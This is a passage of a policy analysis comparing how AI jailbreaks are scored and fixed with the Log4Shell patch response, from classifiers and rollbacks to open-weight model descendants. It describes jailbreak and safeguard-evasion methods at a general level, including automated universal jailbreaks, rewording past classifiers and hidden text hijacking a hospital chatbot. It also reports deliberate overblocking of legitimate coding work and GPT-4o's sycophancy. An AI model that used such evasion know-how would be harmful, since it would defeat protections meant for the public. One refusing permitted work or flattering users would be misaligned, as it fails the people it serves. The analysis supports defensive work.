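The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already described the choice of baseline as an open question, and Anthropic's draft does not resolve it. The draft states that the baseline moves but includes no measure of the total risk from all the models people can use.

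Software security handles a similar problem with two scores. Log4Shell's CVSS base score stays the same, while its score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, changes with the evidence. In February 2024, more than two years after the patch, Log4Shell had an EPSS score of about 97.6%, higher than 99.998% of published flaws, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*. Raters could likewise score each jailbreak twice, once against the tools available that day and once against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2026. Developers could use the current score to decide what to fix first, and governments could use the fixed one to track how much dangerous help had become available.

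Scores can also rise as attackers' methods improve. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated way to refine jailbreaks using only a model's outward responses. In April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. A technique that once took months of specialist work may soon take an afternoon, which should raise its discoverability score. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and someone has to reassess it when attackers' methods or rival models improve.

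### One severe result from a narrow technique

The rater adds the scores for each axis together, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A confidential technique that gave experts a devastating attack on a single target could get a lower total than a well-known trick that helped novices slightly with many tasks. Anthropic addresses this with the discretionary increase for severe outputs, which would probably work for a flaw like Log4Shell.

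But the rater has to see the severe output first. Researchers who test a jailbreak responsibly tend to use harmless or artificial targets, as Amazon's did, so their reports will rarely contain a new flaw in critical software. An attacker with the same technique would aim at real systems. Raters should therefore score narrow techniques by the worst result they can reasonably expect, even if nobody has produced it yet.

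The damage also depends on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber says the same jailbreak is a very different problem in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. In its experience, most organisations never use the CVSS metrics that cover their own circumstances. They rank flaws by the base score, and Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision process that considers more than severity. Companies that build products on AI models could easily repeat the mistake by treating a CJS level as a measure of their own risk.

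The scale also doesn't account for how a fix would affect defenders. Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that Anthropic could not remove the capability behind Amazon's findings without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. A severity score can reasonably omit this effect, but developers need to consider it when choosing a response. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's answer, and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. In Amazon's case, separate scores would have recorded both facts in dispute, that the requests looked defensive and that one answer contained exploit code.

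### Who assigns the score

Developers have an interest in low scores, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute severity even with established testers. Anthropic's floor prevents a developer from lowering the final level, but not from giving low scores on the axes that determine it. Capability gain is especially open to this, because a single zero ends the assessment and the developer might be the one choosing which rival models to test and how thoroughly.

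Severity scores can also be wrong because of honest mistakes. The flaw left in Log4j 2.15.0, for example, was first scored far too low and later corrected. Anthropic's rules would permit a similar correction for a jailbreak, but someone would have to reassess the score.

Governments could judge severity instead, but they aren't neutral. The NSA had reportedly pressed for controls on Anthropic's models before Amazon's report. For CNAS's process to be credible, CAISI and the NSA would need to publish the reasons for their judgments, at least in general terms.

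Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body to own the scale. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security and is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. That system covers a wider range of problems, including tampering with training data and misaligned agents. Its founding members include the article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, so developers would have a say in the result without controlling it.

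So far the industry has done this work itself. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, which suggests that developers are converging on a common approach, though not necessarily on Anthropic's draft. A common scale would let an outside tester check a developer's score by applying the same rules to the same jailbreak, but the tester would need to see the original report.

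## Fixing a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model has five main options for fixing a jailbreak it has judged to be serious, and the fastest ones change the least. The table lists the options roughly from fastest to slowest, although a rollback can be quicker than a new classifier.

| Fix | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts or access | Who can use the model | The model and its safeguards |
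| Changing the system prompt | The instructions the model receives before each conversation | The weights and the classifiers |
| Updating a safety classifier | Which requests and answers get through | The weights |
| Rolling back | The model version, including its weights | Any flaw the earlier version shares |
| Retraining | The weights | Often the underlying knowledge, which is hard to remove once a model has learned it |

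### What each fix costs and how it fails

Cutting off access is the quickest and bluntest fix. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within about five hours of receiving the government's letter, which stopped both the reported jailbreak and all legitimate use. Suspending individual accounts does less damage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), when monitoring flags an account, the company can watch it more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to biology and cybersecurity capabilities, or ban it. A business that builds on the model can label each request with an identifier for the customer who sent it, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI still calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", because its automated systems may flag useful defensive work. A ban also doesn't fix the jailbreak, which keeps working for other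 users and for a banned user who opens a new account.

Rewriting the system prompt takes hours, and users do not have to install anything. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.6's rules about asking for confirmation before risky actions in the system prompt, partly so it can change them quickly. Such changes usually disrupt users little, although a badly worded instruction can make the model overcautious in unrelated conversations. But an instruction only makes a behaviour less likely, and many jailbreaks work by getting the model to ignore its instructions. A new system prompt is therefore better at reducing unwanted behaviour in ordinary use than at stopping a determined attacker.

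Updating a safety classifier takes longer because the developer has to produce examples of the jailbreak, train the classifier on them and test the result. The Chinese security company Sangfor has automated most of this work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sangfor's system needs 16 to 24 hours for each new threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Anthropic announced Fable 5's new classifier 18 days after the suspension, but in that time it also had to review Amazon's report with the government. A stricter classifier can block harmless requests by mistake, and it still fails when an attacker finds wording that it does not recognise as dangerous.

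Rolling back to an earlier version of a model took OpenAI about a day in April 2025. A rollback replaces the weights, so it can remove a fault completely, but users lose whatever the newer version did better. It works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. Anthropic had no earlier public version of Fable 5 to restore in June 2026, because the model had been out for only two days when the government heard about the jailbreak. Anthropic passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which works like a rollback for those requests only.

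Retraining the model is the slowest option. The developer adjusts the weights, often by rewarding better answers, and then has to retest the whole model because any of its behaviour may have changed. OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT.

Retraining can also have mixed results. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on extra examples aimed at weak points in how its earlier models handled biology questions. In OpenAI's tests, the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But the rate of safe responses to the most dangerous prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Retraining doesn't reliably stop jailbreaks either. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that attackers had publicly broken even some of the best methods within hours of their release.

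### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by updating a classifier, and the effect on legitimate users depends on which requests the company chooses to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are dangerous in the wrong hands but routine for professional security testers. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. It expects many low-risk requests to get through, but it deliberately blocks a large share of them.

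Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin. No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the developer has to choose which mistakes it prefers. With a wide margin, the classifier blocks any request that doesn't look clearly safe, so it misses fewer attacks but blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any of its previous models.

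The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier allows requests that are probably harmless, and the dangerous ones require a stronger jailbreak. Anthropic says Amazon's technique allowed only requests within the margin.

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. However, the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, because asking a model to find flaws in code looks a lot like asking it to debug the code. Users had already complained before this change that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government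 ban*.

Even a small increase in the share of harmless requests that are wrongly blocked can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. If a stricter classifier catches 99 of the attacks instead of 95, but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless requests instead of 1%, it stops four more attacks and about 10,000 more harmless requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each attack could do, such as shutting down a hospital, and on whether the attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere.

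Anthropic's announcement did not include the real figures for harmless requests. But if weaker models could do the same tasks, as Anthropic's comparison tests suggested, the new classifier probably did more to end the suspension than to hinder attackers.

When a request is blocked by mistake, having Opus 4.8 answer it limits the harm, and OpenAI does something similar. Its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for its previous models, and people using ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex, can retry a prompt on a less capable model. This works well for a programmer with a simple bug, but less well for a defender who needs the stronger model to understand a difficult flaw.

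### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

The best-documented rollback was a response to sycophancy, not a jailbreak. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored use of the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported on April 29 that free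 users already had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

The new system prompt partly fixed the problem within hours, and the rollback then removed the faulty weights, giving OpenAI time for slower work. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, described plans to refine training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

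Retraining had caused the problem. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A developer that retrains a model to stop a jailbreak also risks introducing a fault that its tests do not measure.

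The rollback worked well because OpenAI had a better version ready and nobody was trying to bring the fault back. A rollback is less promising against a jailbreak. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer safeguards, the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. Rolling back to GPT-5.5 would therefore have given attackers a less capable model, but probably not one that was harder to jailbreak.

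### Why a classifier resembles a firewall rule

A safety classifier blocks known ways of reaching a dangerous capability but leaves the capability in the model's weights, much as the firewall rules that organisations used against Log4Shell blocked known attacks without removing the vulnerability.

OpenAI has measured how much capability remains behind its safeguards. With blocking switched off, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cybersecurity tasks using the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely impaired its skill. With the safeguards on, the same attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further mitigations. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute also switched off the model's cyber classifiers for an evaluation that began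 in July 2026, to measure the underlying abilities. Switching them off makes a difference only because the classifiers leave those abilities in the model.

CNAS traces the weakness to how classifiers learn. They estimate the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples. Better examples make the estimate more accurate, but some requests will still be misclassified, and attackers can search for them.

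Log4j needed repeated fixes until its maintainers restricted the dangerous feature. Anthropic cannot easily restrict Fable 5's ability to exploit flaws, because the same skill is part of what users pay for. A classifier's maintainers can therefore expect to keep correcting it for as long as the model is in use.

Some newer safeguards are probably harder to fool than a filter that only reads text. For Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output while a second check determines whether to block it. An attacker who can disguise a request may find it harder to disguise the model's internal activity. Even so, on deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and only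 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

### Whether a fix stops the next variant

In 2024 most jailbreak researchers were trying to build a defence that would resist every attack from the start. Peng and colleagues proposed accepting that some attacks would succeed and blocking each new family of jailbreaks as soon as possible. They tested this on six families. For each, they took one successful example, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar prompts, and trained a classifier on the results.

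The best version cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold, with only a small rise in refusals of harmless requests. For altered versions of those attacks that the classifier had not seen, the reduction was more than 15-fold. Without the extra prompts, attacks of both sorts succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

These results are strong evidence that a fix can cover more than the exact text in a report, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past the new classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the defence works might design attacks to evade it.

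Later work produced similar gains and exposed some gaps. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds missing from its training. The paper's own system learns from unfamiliar-looking requests and stopped all the attacks after a median of two updates. But Ming and colleagues found that this system never reacted to two new categories of harmful request, because people had written the requests in ordinary language.

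Sangfor's automated system dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats it faced between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little available training data, which the company's staff took over after two failed attempts. On attacks the team reproduced from other researchers' work, the updated classifier scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. However, some of the team work for Sangfor, and the system handles only single requests or exchanges, while a serious attempt to misuse a model like GPT-5.6 can involve hundreds of steps.

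Official testers had more mixed results with the most capable models. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. But in April 2026 the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder.

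The clearest public evidence that variants of a jailbreak survive a fix comes from GPT-5.6. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the institute tried again. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

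Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the reasoning of the system that monitored the model, and saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged a request. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. Repeated fixes therefore seem to make jailbreaks more expensive without eliminating them. A price of $14,000 would deter most curious amateurs, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

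Whether a rapid response is enough depends on how quickly a jailbreak can cause harm. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate if a single answer can do substantial damage. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so the effort rises steeply for an attacker who needs a new jailbreak at every step. It expects that someone building a biological weapon would also need repeated help, but calls this a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong, a classifier deployed a day after the first dangerous answer could be too late.

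### Checking that a fix works

The developer should test a new classifier on the original jailbreak, on variants kept out of the training data, and on jailbreaks it fixed earlier. A classifier that blocks the original may have learned to recognise little beyond that one text. Sangfor releases a new classifier only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any older one. Sangfor trains each version from the same starting point on all the examples it has kept, so it can discard a bad version and go back to the previous one.

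False refusals need a separate test. Before one update, Sangfor's classifier caught 97% of attacks that used role-play, but it also blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests. Testing only on attacks would have revealed almost nothing to fix. Sangfor retrained the classifier on both harmful and harmless examples in the same style, after which it blocked less than 2% of harmless requests and still caught as many attacks.

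Developers can also use real conversations to estimate these mistakes before a release. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers, and used the results to forecast how often the model would break its rules. Anthropic could run a new classifier over past coding requests and count the harmless ones it would block. Publishing that count next to the 99% figure would let users weigh the classifier's benefits against its mistakes.

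Outside testers are valuable because they have less reason to want the fix to pass, but they need more access than an ordinary user. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes and versions of its models without certain guardrails, and turned off some protections so that the institute could probe the others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later generation of Anthropic's classifiers and credits the institute, CAISI and FAR.AI with attacking various versions.

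The testers also need to check the version that the public uses. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying the final update. Later changes can also undo a fix, so the checks have to continue. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran a new set of safety tests that included jailbreaks.

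### Pinned versions and cloud partners

Business customers often pin their products to a dated version of a model so that its behaviour does not change unexpectedly. A customer who stays on the old version will not receive a fix made by rollback or retraining, because both change the model's weights. In its accounts of the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI described only what happened in ChatGPT and did not explain what businesses using the model through the API should do.

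A classifier is easier to add to pinned versions than a change to the weights, because it is separate from them. A developer could place the same text filter in front of every version it hosts. But OpenAI has to train a separate classifier for each model if the classifier monitors internal activity, because the patterns differ, so one built for GPT-5.6 Sol would not protect GPT-5.5 without further work. Anthropic did not say in its June announcement whether the new cyber classifier also covered its older models. It may have been less necessary for those models, since they are less capable than Fable 5.

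The same model can also have different safeguards depending on how people access it. In April, OpenAI (2026) updated its GPT-5.5 safety report to add information about safeguards for the API, and its rules for acting against accounts differ between products. A developer that has tested a fix in its own chatbot still needs to test it everywhere else it offers the model.

Cloud partners add another step to fixing a hosted model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5 through their cloud services. Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms first, on July 1, and promised to restore access through the three partners "as quickly as possible". It did not explain the delay, so it is unclear whether the partners were waiting for the new classifier or for something else. Keeping the model offline there was at least safer than restoring it without the fix. To fix an urgent jailbreak in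 a model already running on a partner's servers, the developer would need an agreement that lets it update the safeguards immediately or requires the partner to do so by a deadline.

Pinned versions of a hosted model are the closest equivalent to the unpatched copies of Log4j that stayed in use after the fix. Unlike Apache, the model's developer can retire the old version, which forces customers to move to a newer one and test their products again.

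## Getting a fix to every copy

Apache released a repaired version of Log4j but had no way to replace the copies already in use. Every organisation had to find and replace its own vulnerable copies, and many still have not. Security specialists use the term "long tail" for copies that stay vulnerable long after a fix is available.

### Four years of vulnerable downloads

Programmers usually get Log4j through build tools, which assemble a program from its parts. These tools download it from Maven Central, the main public repository for Java libraries. Maven Central still offers the old versions, so a build tool that requests a vulnerable one will get it. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing such libraries, counts downloads of the vulnerable versions.

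In the first month after disclosure, people downloaded Log4j more than 10 million times, and 43% of those downloads were of vulnerable versions (IT Pro, *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, 2022). The share was still 41% in February and early March 2022 (HEAL Security, *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software*, 2022). It had fallen to about one in four a year after disclosure, according to the technology site Cloud Wars, and to 13% by late 2024 (SC Media, 2024). In 2025 it was again 13%, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads (Sonatype, *Unnecessary Risk*, 2025).

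The share therefore fell by more than two-thirds in three years and then stopped falling. The number of vulnerable downloads fell much less, because Log4j became more popular. There were at least 4.3 million in the first month and more than 3 million in an average month of 2025. That is a drop of about a fifth, if Sonatype counted the same files in both years.

The 2025 share also varied widely among the ten countries with the most software developers. It was 29% in India, 28% in China and 22% in Japan, but 9% in the United States and 8% in both Brazil and France. The UK's share was 14%, according to IT Pro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*. Sonatype does not explain these differences. It located each download by internet address, so when a company in Mumbai builds a program on a rented American server, the download would probably count as American.

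Sonatype benefits when the problem looks large, because it sells products that block vulnerable libraries. Its counts are hard to dismiss because they come from the repository's own logs, but as Sonatype says, "Downloads are events, not installs or unique apps." A build server that fetches the same old file every night adds 365 downloads a year for one program. A manufacturer may download the file once and ship it to thousands of customers. Researchers and attackers also download vulnerable versions to test exploits on them. SC Media was therefore wrong to describe the 13% as a share of active installations.

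Two other security companies have measured something closer to real use. Contrast Security, which monitors programs while they run, found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications in late 2024, according to IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. That is close to Sonatype's figure, although the two companies counted different things. Tenable found that 72% of organisations were still vulnerable a year after disclosure, according to Cloud Wars. This figure is much higher, probably because one forgotten copy was enough for an organisation to count as vulnerable.

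13% is low compared with other Java libraries. Sonatype reports that after the maintainers of commons-lang fixed a flaw in July 2025, 99.88% of downloads of the affected component in the following months were still vulnerable. That flaw can only crash a program, so it was less urgent than Log4Shell. It was also much harder for users to fix, because many older programs use a version of the library so different from the current one that switching would require rewriting large amounts of code. Log4j users had an easier upgrade, and government orders and weeks of headlines prompted them to make it.

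### Why the old versions stay in use

Many people who use Log4j never chose it. A programmer might pick an invoice-reading library that relies on a second library, which relies on Log4j. Google researchers examined every package in Maven Central and found that 35,863, more than 8%, depended on vulnerable Log4j code as of December 16, 2021. Most did so through other packages, according to MaGe Linux Operations' *How Deep Is the Log4j Vulnerability in Maven Central?*. To fix the invoice library, the second library's maintainers must first adopt the new Log4j, and then the invoice library's maintainers must adopt the new version of the second library. If either group has lost interest in its project, the programmer has to find another way to get the fix. In a large company, it may also be unclear which team is responsible.

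Old versions also persist because programmers pin them, as business customers do with hosted models. A build file usually specifies the exact version of each library. Programmers then copy the file into new projects, so a vulnerable version can spread to software written after Apache published the fix. Sonatype adds that companies reward managers for new features rather than maintenance, and that security tools often produce long lists of warnings without identifying which upgrade would be safe.

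Apache had no list of users, so it could not contact the people who were slow to upgrade. Maven Central could in principle have deleted the vulnerable versions. But Ilkka Turunen, Sonatype's field chief technology officer, told IT Pro that this might do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve, because some organisations have legitimate reasons, and sometimes a legal duty, to be able to rebuild old software.

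### Software inventories

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. As its main long-term remedy, it recommended that every organisation keep an accurate inventory of its machines and programs, and that software makers supply a bill of materials listing the components in each product. The US government, as a large customer, could make such lists a condition of purchase. The government had no central inventory of its own software, and the Board suggested that CISA explore creating one for all federal agencies.

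The evidence for this remedy is mixed. The best-prepared organisations also had more staff and better procedures, so it is hard to tell how much their inventories helped. The Board consulted organisations that used bills of materials, but none had found Log4j with them. It also heard that cataloguing software in enough detail could take a prohibitive amount of work. The Board's recommendation therefore depends partly on tools that did not yet exist in 2022.

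An inventory also goes out of date, for instance when someone restores an old backup. The Board wanted organisations to have procedures that stop vulnerable versions from coming back. Sonatype suggests setting the internal repository through which a company gets its libraries to block known vulnerable versions. Any exception would need a named owner and an end date. Sonatype sells this kind of control, but the advice is sensible because the block keeps out new vulnerable copies even if the company has not found all the old ones.

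### Where the copies of a model are

Model developers know much more than Apache about some copies of their products and almost nothing about others.

| Where the copy is | Can the developer find it? | Can the developer change it? | Can the developer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cloud partner's servers | Yes | Yes, if the contract allows it or the partner cooperates | Yes, on the same condition |
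| A licensed private installation | It knows the customer, but perhaps not every machine | It can supply an update, which the customer has to install | Only if the licence or the software provides for it |
| An independent company that hosts an open-weight model | Usually, because the company advertises the service | No, but it can ask the company to update | No |
| A public download | No | No, but it can publish a new version | No |
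| A fine-tuned, compressed or merged descendant | Only if someone has posted it publicly and identified its origin | No; whoever made it has to rebuild it | No |

A licensed private installation is a copy that a customer runs in its own data centre under a contract. A bank might want one so that its records never leave the building. If the bank's machines have no internet connection, the supplier cannot see the model in use or update it remotely. The supplier could build in a licence key that expires every few months and make installing the current version a condition of renewal. The bank might reasonably object to a product that could stop working because of a dispute with the supplier.

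The supplier may also be a different company from the developer. NVIDIA's *gpt oss 120b* (2025) offers OpenAI's open-weight model to companies and governments that want to run it on their own premises or in private clouds. NVIDIA can identify its support customers, but OpenAI may not know who they are.

Many people use open-weight models through companies that run the models for them, so when a company installs a fix, all its customers get it at once. These customers also seem to abandon old models quickly. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked the ten most popular open models each month on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many hosts. Meta's models handled 37.4% of this traffic in January 2025, but by August none was among the ten. People who build on downloaded weights have been slower to switch. In February 2026, Meta's Llama models were still the basis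 for 11% of new modified versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Those altered versions are the hardest copies to fix. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, often for a specialised job. Compression stores the weights less precisely so the model can run on a cheaper machine. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Constellation Research (2026) quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 descendants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

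A fix would have to pass down this family tree one step at a time, much as a new Log4j has to pass through each library that relies on it. For example, the Hugging Face user 66ton99 converted gpt-oss-120b to a different software format, starting from a version that LM Studio had already converted. If OpenAI corrected the original, LM Studio would have to convert it again before 66ton99 could do the same. Fine-tuning takes more work to repeat, because the person who did it needs the original training data and has to test the result. Someone who merged three models would need a corrected copy of each affected parent.

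Hugging Face has a tag that records which model another was built from, and Lambert and Brand used it to count each model's descendants. A developer could use the same tag to find out who should rebuild their versions. But the developer would miss models whose uploaders left out the tag and models that were never uploaded.

A fix would reach most new users if the handful of groups hosting the most popular copies replaced their files promptly. Those users would get the corrected model without having to know about the flaw. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models on the site, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Some of the popular copies belong to people other than the developer. In an early tally on Hugging Face, LM Studio's version of the smaller gpt-oss-20b had 750,000 downloads,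 while OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b had 430,000.

### The release of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence on August 5, 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *gptoss 120b*. Lambert and Brand found that people had downloaded it from Hugging Face 37.8 million times by May 23, 2026, about six times as often as the next most popular model of similar size. The newsletter Interconnects put monthly downloads at 3.2 million, while OpenAI's Hugging Face page has shown 4.34 million.

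These figures don't measure the number of people or running copies either. Lambert and Brand count any request to Hugging Face's servers for a model's files as a download, including requests from automated tests. They also point out that a company can download a model once and run it on many of its own machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses unique downloads instead, which should remove some repeat requests, but even a perfect count of downloads would miss the copies that people pass to each other directly.

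*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this release, which it calls "not reversible", with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025. If OpenAI deleted the files from its Hugging Face page, existing copies would keep working. OpenAI also could not withdraw permission to use them, because the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms.

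Deletion would still make the model harder to find, which might deter the mildly curious. But a copy of OpenAI's *gpt oss 120b* is also available on CNB, another hosting site, and OpenAI would have to persuade each site separately. Deleting the files would also break legitimate products that fetch them automatically, and researchers would lose the version they need to repeat experiments. Turunen made the same objection to deleting old versions of Log4j. The objection is weaker if the model is dangerous to the public, but deletion also helps less, because the people most determined to misuse the model are the most likely to have saved a copy.

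### Who gains from an update

An update that nobody can force reaches only the people who choose to install it. With Log4j, the person who decides is usually the one at risk. A shop that runs a vulnerable server may lose its data to criminals, so it has a good reason to install the patch. If it doesn't, the cause is probably ignorance, cost or lack of time. An attacker who keeps an old copy of Log4j gains only something to practise on.

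A jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons or computer attacks endangers people other than the user. Someone who wants that help benefits from the flaw, so he will keep the old copy despite better inventories, clearer warnings and easier upgrades. The update may reach nearly every well-meaning user and still miss the few people it was meant to stop.

One objection is that Log4Shell also harmed people who had no say in whether to patch. When a company lost its customers' data, the customers were harmed too. The Board notes that Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, exploited the flaw, and such networks commonly attack third parties. Self-interest was evidently not enough for some companies, since the Federal Trade Commission's threat of legal action reportedly prompted a lot of protective work. These facts weaken the contrast between the two cases, but even a careless company did not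 want its servers hacked, and a possible fine gave it one more reason to act. A fine for using an outdated model would do little to deter someone already planning a serious crime.

Publishing a corrected model is worthwhile even if the developer cannot recall the old one, because some would-be attackers are lazy or unskilled. If the developer and the people who publish popular converted copies replaced their files, someone who searched for the model a month later would probably get the corrected version. This could prevent some casual misuse, but it would not stop anyone prepared to look for an older copy.

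Attackers might also give up an old model because newer ones are more capable. Someone who refused every update would fall further behind each year, and defenders would have time to fix the software flaws the old model could find. This argument works better for computer attacks than for biological weapons, because people can patch software but the biology of a dangerous virus does not go out of date. An attacker could also keep the old model for forbidden questions and use a new one for everything else.

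### A hospital with an open-weight chatbot

The argument about incentives does not apply to every flaw in a model. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot based on gpt-oss-120b on its own server to summarise letters and answer patients' questions. Someone discovers that hidden text in a referral letter can make the chatbot reveal other patients' records. This flaw would harm the hospital itself, as Log4Shell would, so the hospital would want the update.

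It would also face most of the obstacles that slowed the response to Log4j. The hospital probably bought the chatbot from a supplier and may not know which model it contains. The supplier may have fine-tuned someone else's compressed copy on medical text, and would then have to repeat the fine-tuning with the corrected weights. Clinicians would have to test the chatbot again, because the new version might summarise a letter differently or leave out a drug allergy that the old one always mentioned. A model update could therefore be closer to the difficult commons-lang upgrade than to the Log4j patch. Until the new version was ready, the hospital could use a compensating measure, such as cutting off the chatbot's access to records.

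An inventory would help. The hospital's entry for the chatbot should list the original model and version, who converted or fine-tuned it, which systems it can reach, and who is responsible for updating it. It should also include a fingerprint of the weights file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the developer published the fingerprints of its affected versions, the hospital could check for an exact match in minutes. A compressed or fine-tuned copy would have a different fingerprint, so the supplier would need to record where it came from.

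Now suppose the flaw is a jailbreak that gets gpt-oss-120b to explain how to make a nerve agent. The hospital would still want the update, to keep its chatbot from giving such answers to patients or staff. But updating the hospital's copy would do very little for public safety, because anyone who wanted the instructions could download the old model and ask it privately.

A model update can work as a patch when the flaw endangers the person who holds the copy. Many flaws do this, including hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, answers that leak private data, and bad medical advice that could expose a hospital to lawsuits. When a jailbreak helps the holder harm others, an update protects the public only from people who install it or who never find the old version.

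Some people have no strong interest either way and don't want to hurt anyone. A student might keep an old model because it refuses fewer harmless questions, and a safety researcher might need it to study the flaw that the update removes. The student might well switch if the new version worked as well, so developers have a practical reason to avoid updates that make a model more restrictive than necessary.

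### Applying the Log4j figure to a model

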